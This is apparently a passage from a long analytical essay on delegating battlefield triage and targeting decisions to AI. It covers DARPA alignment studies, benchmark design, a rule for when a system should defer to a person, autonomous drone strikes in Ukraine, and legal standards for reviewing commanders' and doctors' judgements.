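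The researchers shortened the scenarios, added a standard injury score for each casualty and ran another study. This time similarity predicted both trust and delegation for volume of life, but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same data using the choices of a larger reference group, similarity predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. The new scoring method may be better, but they adopted it after the old one had failed, so the result for quality of life needs testing on new participants.

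*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a more recent evaluation by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 military medical staff and uses different attributes. The four attributes are how far people favour patients who were not to blame for their injuries, how far they favour their own unit, how much they protect themselves, and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the ones they have. When participants had to choose between a system matched to a profile and an unmatched one, they chose the matched system 85% of the time.

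That meets the target for the programme's second phase. According to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the contractors, the phase began in April 2025 and aimed to raise this preference from 60% to 85%. It also extended the work to cybersecurity and to systems that act without a person supervising each decision. British and American researchers ran related trials with medics in October 2025, according to Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making*.

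The medics could not answer "neither", so the 85% figure does not mean that 85% of them would hand over a decision. In McVay and colleagues' evaluation, the correlation between similarity and trust was about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 members of the public three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family, and let them reject all three. Participants did so in 12% of choices when the task was to consult an adviser, but in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. When asking for advice, they most often chose an adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40%). The results suggest that people may want different things from an adviser than from a system that acts for them, although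 the participants were not medics choosing whom to save.

### Three ways to handle the disagreement

An army that wanted a system to allocate blood could train it to copy one accountable person's decisions, to average many people's answers, or to keep the full range of answers and treat disagreement as a warning.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can show how the first two work. A language model scores each option on the relevant attributes, and a formula picks the option closest to a target profile. Suppose the attribute is a preference for the casualty more likely to survive. Giving both units to the driver scores 0, giving one to each soldier scores 0.5, and giving both to the gunner scores 1. Of the ten medics, the six who chose the gunner have a profile of 0.9, and the four who chose the driver have a profile of 0.1.

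If the system copies a senior surgeon with a profile of 0.1, the driver gets the blood. The surgeon can explain and answer for the priorities behind that decision, and the system will apply them consistently. But the gunner's chance of survival is 50% instead of 90% because the army copied this surgeon rather than a colleague, and the gunner had no say in that choice.

Averaging the ten profiles gives 0.58 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). The closest option is 0.5, so the system gives each soldier one unit. None of the ten medics would do this, and it saves the fewest lives on average. A majority vote on the decision avoids this by choosing the gunner, but it does so every time, so casualties like the driver would never get the blood, although four medics in ten would have given it to them. Adams and colleagues make a related criticism of standard training from human feedback, which they say can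 reflect preferences only on average.

Averaging experts' answers works better for questions of fact. If nine medics each have a 20% chance of misjudging whether a wound is fatal, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But there is no reason to expect that medics who weigh urgency differently are making random errors that cancel out.

A system that keeps the full range of expert answers would show the medic that experts split six to four. It could act without help when all ten agreed, for example if the gunner had only a broken finger. Under the test that DARPA borrowed from medical imaging, giving both units to either soldier would pass, since some experts chose each, and splitting the blood would fail. The test can exclude a bad option, but it doesn't show which of the remaining two to choose.

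A warning takes time to deal with, and the driver may die while the medic considers it. The reported split may also be inaccurate. If six out of ten medics favour the gunner, the true share among all medics could plausibly be from about 31% to 83%. *When Disagreement Matters*, which discusses national-security AI more broadly, adds that the value of disagreement depends on the forum that receives it. A warning would not help either soldier if nobody were watching the screen.

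An army could combine the methods by pooling medics' estimates of survival, using a named surgeon's priorities and warning the medic when the panel is divided. The system would then use the surgeon's priorities to decide the case only if the medic had no time to respond.

### Copying an expert's errors

A system that copies an expert's mistakes may also learn the wrong priorities from them. Suppose a surgeon wants to save the most lives but wrongly believes that the blood would give the driver a 50% chance of survival, when the true chance is 30%. By that estimate, treating the driver saves 1.0 people on average (0.5 + 0.5), compared with 0.9 for treating the gunner, so the driver gets the blood. A system that sees only this choice may conclude that the surgeon puts urgency ahead of saving lives. It would then apply that priority even in cases where the surgeon would have estimated the chances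 correctly.

Defenders can reply that a system should take its priorities from the expert but its survival estimates from medical data. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* supports this separation, arguing that people who delegate decisions must weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and available actions. In the example, a system with the surgeon's real aim and the correct 30% figure would give the blood to the gunner. Cohn and colleagues moved toward this separation by showing every participant the same injury scores, so differences in their choices are less likely to reflect a misread wound.

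The reply works for factual errors if developers can separate them from values, but not when the expert's priorities are themselves wrong. Two of the attributes in McVay and colleagues' evaluation were favouring one's own unit and favouring patients who were not to blame. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A system matched to a medic who puts their own unit first could therefore break the law, and the medic might trust it more because it shares that priority.

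Trust is a poor safeguard here, because earlier research cited by Park and colleagues found that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. An army could rule out unlawful priorities before matching a system to anyone. It would also need to measure casualties' outcomes, because medics' willingness to delegate doesn't show that more patients survive.

### Measuring how ethically difficult a situation is

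A separate DARPA programme, ASIMOV, seeks to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous weapon and how ready the weapon is to handle it. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes a two-phase, 24-month project. DARPA asks contractors to break five Defense Department principles, including "traceable" and "governable", into quantities they can measure in simulations, and to take account of humanitarian law and rules of engagement.

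Under the call, each measure should also cover as many situations as possible, and researchers must check how much small changes in a scenario alter its scores. In the second phase, contractors must find the smallest number of dimensions that keeps 90% of the coverage.

DARPA had awarded seven contracts for the programme by December 2024 (DARPA, 2024). The programme does not build weapons. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

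*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that appears to come from this work. DARPA funded it, it uses ASIMOV's terms, and several of the researchers work for Kitware, which holds one of the seven contracts. In an example where a drone identifies vehicles, the paper rates rain, fog, altitude and the time from solar noon on a scale from 10 to 100. The lowest rating becomes the task's "ethical difficulty", so that a success never earns more credit than the easiest factor justifies. A drone flying at the greatest height in the thickest fog would face a difficulty of only 10 if there was no rain.

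The system's score is the lowest difficulty among the tasks it completed, and a separate confidence figure records how many it completed. In a worked example, a drone fails the easiest of three tasks on its second run. Its score rises from 30 to 50 because the easiest task no longer counts, while the confidence figure falls from 100% to about 67%. Anyone who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

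Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone in 215 set-ups that varied its direction of approach, how well its targets were hidden, and how many civilians were present and how close they were. The drone usually identified vehicles correctly and completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in easy conditions. A test of mission success alone would have missed this problem. The researchers concluded that nobody should use the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

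But fog and altitude mainly affect how hard it is to see, whereas DARPA's stated aim is to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. By the vehicle example's standards, the shepherd on his phone would be an easy case on a clear day at noon, although officers who could see him perfectly might still disagree about whether to shoot. Researchers could also rate difficulty by showing each situation to a panel of officers and measuring how much they disagree. The shepherd would then rate as difficult in any weather. An enemy tank in fog might rate as easy, because the officers would know from the description that it was a tank. A weapon that had to find the tank through its own sensors would therefore need both ratings.

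## What to delegate, and when a system should hand the decision back

A triage system that shows a medic how experts are divided leaves the decision to the medic. This is one form of deferral, in which a system passes a decision to a person instead of acting on its own judgement. Designers need a rule for which decisions the system should defer, because deferring all of them would save nobody any work, while never deferring would mean applying the designers' reading of "hostile" or "proportionate" even to cases they had not foreseen.

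### A simple rule for asking

Let *q* be the system's confidence that its choice is right, *L* the cost of a wrong choice and *k* the cost of asking a person. If the person always answers correctly, the system should ask when

(1 − *q*) × *L* > *k*

Suppose a system is 97% confident, an error carries a loss (*L*) of 100, and asking carries a loss (*k*) of 2. Acting alone has an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3, which is more than the loss from asking, so the system should ask. At 99% confidence, the expected loss from acting alone is 1, so the system should act. The break-even confidence is 1 − *k* / *L*, which is 98% here.

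Choosing *L* is partly a value judgement. Suppose a drone calculates a 97% probability that the shepherd on his phone is directing an attack. If its army sets the loss from wrongly killing him at 100, the drone hands the decision to an officer. If the army sets it at 20, the expected loss from acting alone is 0.6, and the drone shoots without consulting one.

### What the confidence figure leaves out

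The rule works only if the confidence figure is accurate. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a ground robot whose software reports 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. The figure shows how well the sensor data fit what the software learned in training. It may be reliable in normal light, but an enemy could set up cardboard wheels to fool the sensor, or fog could make every vehicle look like a truck.

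Engineers can use past cases to check whether the system's reported confidence matches how often it was right. For example, if a wrong decision has a loss of 100 and asking a human has a loss of 2, a system that reports 99% confidence will act alone because it calculates an expected loss of 1. If it is right only 90% of the time, the true expected loss is 10, five times the loss from asking. Past cases are less useful when an enemy invents a new tactic.

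Even an accurate confidence figure may cover only the facts. Suppose the drone is right to be 97% sure that the shepherd is helping to arrange an ambush for tomorrow. If he is, 60% of qualified officers would call the threat imminent and allow the shot, and if he isn't, none would. The chance that a randomly chosen officer who knew the truth would allow it is therefore 0.97 × 0.6, or about 58%. A drone that applied the rule to its 97% would ignore the main source of doubt, which is whether the threat counts as imminent.

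Developers could have the system ask a person whenever a panel of experts had disagreed about similar cases. This would flag the shepherd's case but might miss one that nobody foresaw. A villager bringing an old rifle to the gate may look just like an armed intruder on camera. If the panel had agreed about armed intruders and the software had identified the rifle with high confidence, neither test would make the system ask.

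### When asking does not help

People make mistakes too. If the person gives a wrong answer with probability *r*, asking costs *k* + *r* × *L*, so the system should ask only when

(1 − *q* − *r*) × *L* > *k*

In the first example, the benefit of asking disappears once the person is wrong 1% of the time. At 2%, the expected loss is 4 if the system asks and 3 if it acts alone. The relevant error rate is the person's rate on the cases the system passes on, which are probably harder than average. The person may also have little independent information. When the captain of USS Vincennes told headquarters that he proposed to fire, headquarters was relying on what his ship had reported.

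A reviewer may also approve whatever the system proposes. In the first example, asking adds a loss of 2 and can prevent an expected loss of at most 3, so it is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than two-thirds of the system's errors. Devitt describes two ways people lose their sense of control. When a system does almost nothing for hours, their attention fades. When it acts faster than they can follow, they feel powerless and may avoid stepping in so that nobody can blame them.

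The work of answering questions also grows with the number of machines. If each of 100 drones asks one question every ten minutes, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the questions create 50 minutes of work every ten minutes, enough to occupy five people without a break. An army that assigned only one person would get delays or careless approvals.

The rule also needs to specify what the system should do while it waits. A drone looking for parked tanks can usually hold fire, whereas a ship may not survive if it waits for permission to stop an incoming missile. A medical system might continue the current treatment until a doctor answers, but that is a poor default if the treatment is causing the problem.

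### Arguments for delegating

Speed is the strongest military argument for delegation, because a person may not be able to assess several incoming missiles before they arrive. Arkin also argued that machines don't need to protect themselves, so they can wait before firing. A program can apply the same standard to the thousandth car at a checkpoint as to the first.

David Deptula, the retired general who criticised American casualty limits, argues more broadly in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that well-designed weapons with suitable controls can improve the ethical use of force, and that a ban would be counterproductive. His argument depends on what the controls are and whether they work in combat.

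An autonomous weapon that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the people it replaces, but some objections compare it with an unrealistically good soldier. Heller (2023) argues that critics assume a human combatant who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The crew of USS Vincennes did neither when they reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

Bo (2025) replies that comparing humans with autonomous weapons is misleading, and disputes the claim that the weapons will be far more accurate. One reason to doubt the comparison is that people choose the machine's training data, targets and area of operation, so it can inherit their mistakes. An army can also keep a person in charge and use software to check that person's decision. A fair test would therefore compare a person alone, a machine acting within limits that people set, and a person with a machine's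 help.

### A mistaken engagement in Afghanistan

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for the last of these arrangements from personal experience. In August 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and getting closer. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a bullet and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

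Since all the reports agreed, a machine that relied on them would probably also have assigned high confidence to its conclusion and not referred the decision to a person. Better information about where the other Rangers were might have prevented the mistake. Ramos accepts that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, but thinks such software should only inform the decision.

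The incident alone does not establish that conclusion, because the person who made the decision got it wrong. Ramos also argues that close ground combat requires a kind of judgement that AI cannot supply. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from context and social cues. Ramos thinks a computer cannot do this, even with more data, because it only compares its inputs with learned patterns.

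That is a prediction about future machines, and similar predictions about chess and Go turned out to be wrong. But those games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while officers can disagree about whether a man is a threat even when they know exactly what he is doing. A more capable machine could become better than a soldier at working out what the child is doing, but it still could not give an answer about force that all officers would accept.

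Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. But the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both fired on the wrong aircraft over water, so militaries that delegate by terrain should also check who else is likely to be there.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people at all. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking the law. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, but the weapon might not recognise them. The ICRC also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

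For other targets, the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely to change status than a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries troops but may be protected again by the time a weapon reaches it.

Under these limits, machines would not judge whether a person has shown hostile intent, so no autonomous weapon could decide to shoot the shepherd. The limits would still leave questions of proportionality, because a tank may be parked beside a block of flats. They would also prohibit some uses that might harm fewer civilians than the alternative, such as using a small drone to stop a gunman whom troops would otherwise attack with artillery.

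### Whether the law requires a human judgement

Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may make the assessments that humanitarian law requires. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions in attack prescribe an analysis but do not require a person to perform it. Future machines might do it as well as people or better. Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as a product of its history.

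Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, takes the opposite view in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). He argues that the duties to distinguish civilians from military targets and to weigh civilian harm apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines. Both lawyers still allow a weapon to select and attack a target without further human input. Trumbull says the commander must know enough before launch to make the required judgements.

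The difference between Jensen's and Trumbull's views matters most when circumstances change after launch. On Jensen's view, a machine that can reassess civilian harm may continue without a person, while Trumbull's would require the commander's original judgement to still cover the new situation. Even on Jensen's view, the machine has to decide what harm is "excessive", and experts have given very different answers.

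Trumbull's article shows how a commander can reduce the uncertainty in advance. In its example, a drone correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. If it detects 20 armoured vehicles and 40 school buses during the day, it will attack on average 19.8 of the vehicles and four of the buses, so about 17% of its attacks will hit a bus. If it flies at night and detects the same 20 vehicles but only two buses, the figure falls to about 1%.

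Trumbull adds that a bus is unlikely to have children on board at night, and that the operator could keep the drone 500 feet away from schools, where buses usually park. A smaller warhead would reduce the harm to people near a real armoured vehicle. The commander is judging when and where the software's weakness at recognising buses will matter least, since none of these measures improves the software itself.

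That judgement can also fail in a case nobody foresaw. If a town uses its school buses to evacuate families at night, the commander's reason for choosing night no longer holds. The drone will not hand the decision back if it classifies each bus as an armoured vehicle with high confidence, so someone who learns of the evacuation must be able to recall the drone.

### What current rules require

American military policy, the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the EU AI Act and American guidance on medical software all require some human involvement. The table shows what each leaves open.

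| Rule | What it covers | What people must be able to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | American autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Exercise judgement over the use of force | What level is "appropriate" |
| UN expert group's 2026 report | Lethal autonomous weapons | Exercise control and judgement to comply with the law | When and how directly |
| EU AI Act, article 14 | High-risk civilian systems, including many medical ones | Understand, override and stop the system | Which measures suit the risk |
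| US guidance on clinical decision support | Software that advises clinicians | Review the basis of a recommendation | How much reliance is too much |

Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012, reproduces the January 2023 version with comments in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. In a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) urges the Department of Defense to define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement instead of focusing on what operators can do after they activate a weapon.

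Other parts of the directive are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get more input from an operator. This deferral rule depends on time and position, which a machine can measure much more easily than it can determine whether someone's behaviour has become hostile.

Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. According to Scharre, the exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against missiles and other objects. The exceptions for weapons that apply lethal force autonomously do not cover targeting people, so the department requires more review of weapons that might do so.

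The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a set of elements for possible rules. At a preparatory meeting that month, the group's chair described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript).

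States understand that requirement differently. At the same meeting, Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control, while Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned against many national interpretations. Another United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. In 2025, the chair had already asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise control before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

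The draft that delegates considered at the start of September was more specific. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the draft's main components: a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks, human control over any change to the mission, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Austria later said that the group had deleted important paragraphs from the text during its last week, but did not specify which ones in its statement.

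The agreed definition of these weapons is also imprecise. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that the definition covers weapons and components "operating together". In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and these roles can change during a mission. It may therefore be unclear in advance which machines make up the weapon that a person must control.

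In November 2026 the convention's member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. The talks work by consensus, so any state can block a definition it dislikes. Any accord is therefore likely to use another broad phrase, for the same reason that coalition partners leave "imminent" undefined.

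The EU AI Act (2024) excludes systems used only for military purposes, but its rules for high-risk systems cover many medical ones. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which is a standard rather than a rule. A stop button meets part of article 14, but it is little use to a nurse who has no time to look at the screen.

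In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets several legal conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, to allow some software to offer a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to meet the conditions, because a clinician may not have time to check its reasoning.

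This guidance assumes that a clinician makes each decision, whereas the directive allows a weapon to select and attack targets after a commander launches it. Neither approach guarantees careful judgement or rules it out. A doctor can approve a recommendation without reading its basis, and a commander can spend a week choosing the limits for a drone that nobody will contact after launch.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

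In the war in Ukraine, machines have attacked when nobody could take the decision back. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants, probably the first time such drones had killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

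People chose the area in which the drones selected their targets. If only enemy fighters were there, choosing the area had mostly settled who was a lawful target. But a fighter who tried to surrender after the launch would have depended on the drones to recognise the surrender. The ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people would have prohibited the attack.

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Investigators found that the drone had no link to an operator and used a commercial Nvidia chip to steer itself. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

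The drone had no way to get help from a person. It might have turned away if it had detected the building in time, but a better judgement about whether the tanks were a lawful target would not have corrected its course. The people who launched it could have considered how likely it was to miss and who was nearby. Propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature, so the ICRC's proposed limits would have ruled out this use of an autonomous weapon even if the tanks had been supplying an army.

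Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that human control becomes an illusion when jamming prevents operators from seeing what their drones attack. That is true during the flight, but people still choose the target, the route and whether to launch. Since they cannot correct a mistake later, they have reason to set stricter limits before launch. But jamming also gives armies an incentive to let drones attack without permission, because a drone that needs permission cannot attack once it loses contact.

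### Supervising a prescribing system in stages

In medicine, a system can often start under much closer supervision. Suppose a health service lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit.

The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so the people who approve the list decide much of what counts as proportionate treatment before any patient uses the system. It cannot prescribe isotretinoin capsules, which can clear severe acne but can also cause serious birth defects. The list reduces *L* in the deferral rule, so the system can act alone at a lower level of confidence. But the list may also leave a patient with severe acne without the drug that would help most, unless the system refers them to a doctor.

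Suppose the health service also reduces its supervision in stages:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

During the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. Later reviews can only limit the harm and help prevent the next mistake. The stages also give the health service evidence about the system before the system acts more freely, if the physicians examine the cases rather than merely approve them.

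Five hundred patients are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 2,000, there is only about a 22% chance of seeing one among the first 500 (1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰). A small weekly sample after that could miss such mistakes for a long time. This risk is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a drug that can kill with one dose, because patients may notice a problem with the cream and stop using it.

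The health service can delegate gradually because physicians can review each case and most mistakes are probably reversible. Armies can do some of this by having officers review a drone's proposed targets in exercises, or in missions where the communication link works. But a drone that performs well on 500 proposals may do worse behind the front line, where the enemy jams the link and tries to deceive the drone.

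### Advance control directives

When a system will be unable to refer decisions to a person, a commander can try to make them beforehand. Devitt proposes that commanders write an advance control directive, in which they authorise what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for people to intervene. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they became unable to decide.

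The commander would work through the mission with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would use simulations to slow down a drone swarm's split-second choices, or to speed up an underwater patrol in which little happens for weeks. They would then agree on permitted actions and the conditions that trigger them, and the commander would sign the directive. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, act within the directive's limits, and keep a record to send to the commander when contact resumed. The team could use that record to improve the next directive.

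Devitt suggests that a directive should cover the system's capabilities, the expected terrain and weather, the permitted missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It should also state which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander has authorised.

For example, a directive might let a drone attack three types of armoured vehicle in one valley before dawn, but require it to return if it detects any other vehicle within 200 metres of the target. These limits would replace the word "excessive" for that mission. The main advantage over a general program is that a commander who knows the valley sets the limits shortly before the attack, rather than an engineer setting them years earlier for every valley.

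Devitt acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that the medical model, the advance care directive, often fails to improve the outcomes that matter to patients. A patient's condition can change quickly, and it is hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment in advance. Devitt replies that armies can limit a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. Rescuing miners from a tunnel is one of the less controversial uses suggested.

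A machine's obedience can also be a weakness. The doctors in Paris, rightly or wrongly, could set aside their patient's written instructions because they thought the instructions did not suit his condition. A drone that follows its directive exactly will carry out an instruction even when it no longer makes sense, unless the directive specifies how to recognise that circumstances have changed.

The two kinds of directive also differ in who accepts the risk. A patient's directive has authority largely because it concerns the patient's own body, whereas a commander's directive puts people near the target at risk without their consent. Devitt accepts that commanders may not be in physical danger but notes that they can still suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress over harm they feel responsible for. That may make commanders more careful, but it does not mean those people have consented.

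The useful lesson from medicine may be how people prepare a directive. Devitt points out that a care directive carries more weight when the patient was well informed and talked repeatedly with experts. Likewise, a commander who ticks a box on a form has not exercised much judgement, and one who received misleading information about the weapon has not made an informed decision.

Even a careful team will fail to plan for some situations. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it comes across a stranded boat carrying citizens of its own country, when helping them would reveal its position. If the directive does not mention stranded boats, the vessel may sail past. The commander could instruct it to call home whenever a situation matches none of the planned scenarios. But the vessel would still have to recognise that the boat was more than an obstacle, and the call might also reveal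 its position.

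## How these judgements are reviewed, and who answers for a machine's

Words like "hostile" and "proportionate" restrain people partly because someone may later examine how they applied them. A soldier who expects an investigation has a reason to check again before firing, and other soldiers or doctors can learn a little more about what the word covers from each published decision. But reviewers know how the case turned out, which the person deciding did not, so they need a test for which mistakes to excuse.

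### The reasonable commander

In the autumn of 1944, German troops under General Lothar Rendulic were retreating from Finland through northern Norway. They burned houses and forced the inhabitants to leave. Rendulic later said he had feared a Soviet advance and needed to delay it, but the advance never came. The law of war allowed an army to destroy enemy property only when military necessity demanded it, but did not define necessity. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg acquitted Rendulic of the charge concerning this destruction. They held that, given the situation as it appeared to him at the time, he could "honestly conclude" that the destruction was necessary, even if he was wrong.

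Lawyers call this bar on hindsight the Rendulic rule. Nobuo Hayashi explains in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023) that a mistake must now be reasonable as well as honest. The ICTY applied a version of this test to proportionality in *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), a judgment on the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. It considered whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

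The ICRC's *The Hostages Trial* reproduces another part of the Rendulic judgment, about Field Marshal Wilhelm List, in whose area German forces had killed thousands of people in reprisals. The judges held that a commander who fails to obtain complete reports cannot use that failure as a defence.

The test still excuses many decisions. Officers disagree so widely about how many civilian deaths are excessive that a prosecutor would often struggle to show that no reasonable commander could have approved an attack. Criminal liability is narrower still. The ICTY held that the crime of attacking civilians covers recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not negligence. A careless attack can therefore break the law of war without making anyone guilty of that crime.

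### Self-defence and the soldier's own account

English criminal law excuses some unreasonable mistakes too. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* cites the Morgan case, in which the court held that an honest mistake of fact can rule out guilt even if it was unreasonable. English courts later took the same approach to self-defence, although the force must still be reasonable on the facts as the defendant believed them to be.

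Suppose a British soldier had shot the man with the yellow jerry can, honestly believing the man was about to set off a bomb. The soldier could have a defence even if a more careful person would have held fire. The soldier's carelessness would matter mainly as evidence that he did not really hold that belief.

Reviewers often have little evidence against which to check a soldier's belief that he was in danger. Investigators often had only the soldier's word against a villager's. Military lawyers told Gaston that they hesitated to second-guess a soldier who said his life had been at risk. Only a handful of cases went to trial, and these almost always ended with the charges dismissed or the soldier cleared, though other soldiers may have faced lesser discipline. One United Nations investigator said that by 2012 hostile intent had become a "very convenient excuse" that often removed the need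 for much investigation.

The lack of convictions does not show that the shootings were justified, because deferential reviewers would have cleared most soldiers either way. Some of the limits meant to protect civilians may have made the problem worse by pushing some attacks into the category that investigators found hardest to examine, self-defence. When commanders tightened the rules on offensive force, some soldiers tried to present their requests to fire as self-defence, which those limits did not cover. A French military lawyer told Gaston that in parts of the NATO-led force, "Troops in Contact", the label for a unit under immediate threat, had become "the magic word" for getting air support.

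### The medical standard of care

Doctors in Britain are not negligent if they followed a practice that "a responsible body of medical opinion" accepts as proper, but honesty alone is not a defence. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* sets out this test, which comes from the 1957 Bolam case. The later Bolitho case allows a court to reject the medical opinion if it has no logical basis. The test does not require a majority of doctors to agree, so one surgeon may offer to operate on the frail woman with the aneurysm and another may advise against it, and neither is necessarily negligent.

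In the Montgomery case of 2015, the UK Supreme Court stopped using the Bolam test to decide which risks a doctor must mention. Inner Temple Library's *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024) explains that doctors must disclose material risks, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position. A risk is also material if the doctor should know that it matters to this particular patient. A surgeon who does not tell the woman that she may never live at home again cannot defend the omission by showing that colleagues would not have told her either.

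In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court returned to the Bolam test to decide which alternative treatments a doctor must discuss with a patient. A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who had chest pains, because in her professional judgement they were not appropriate. The court held that a doctor must discuss the "reasonable" alternatives, and that professional opinion determines which those are. The patient's point of view therefore helps define a "material" risk, but not a "reasonable" alternative.

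| Test | What the reviewer decides | Honest but careless mistake | Honest and careful mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable commander | Could a reasonable commander have made this decision with the information available? | Breach of the law | No breach |
| Crime of attacking civilians | Was the attack on civilians intentional or reckless? | No crime unless reckless | No crime |
| English self-defence | Was the belief honest, and the force reasonable if the belief was true? | Excused | Excused |
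| Bolam and Bolitho | Would a responsible body of doctors, with logical reasons, accept this practice? | Negligent | Not negligent |
| Montgomery | Did the doctor take reasonable care to explain the material risks? | Negligent | Not negligent |

### Two machine errors and the people behind them

A machine has no honest belief for a reviewer to examine. A reviewer can ask whether a reasonable commander would have attacked on the same sensor data, but this only establishes whether the machine's output was acceptable, not who was at fault if it wasn't. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) report in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that humanitarian law applies to humans, not machines, and that people who use an autonomous weapon must be able to reasonably foresee and limit its effects. States disagree about how much those people must know and how far in advance.

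*Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that flags a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat and pattern of activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes, and aid organisations later report that it was not a weapons store. In a similar case, the building could be a bakery, with hot ovens and vans that come and go at night.

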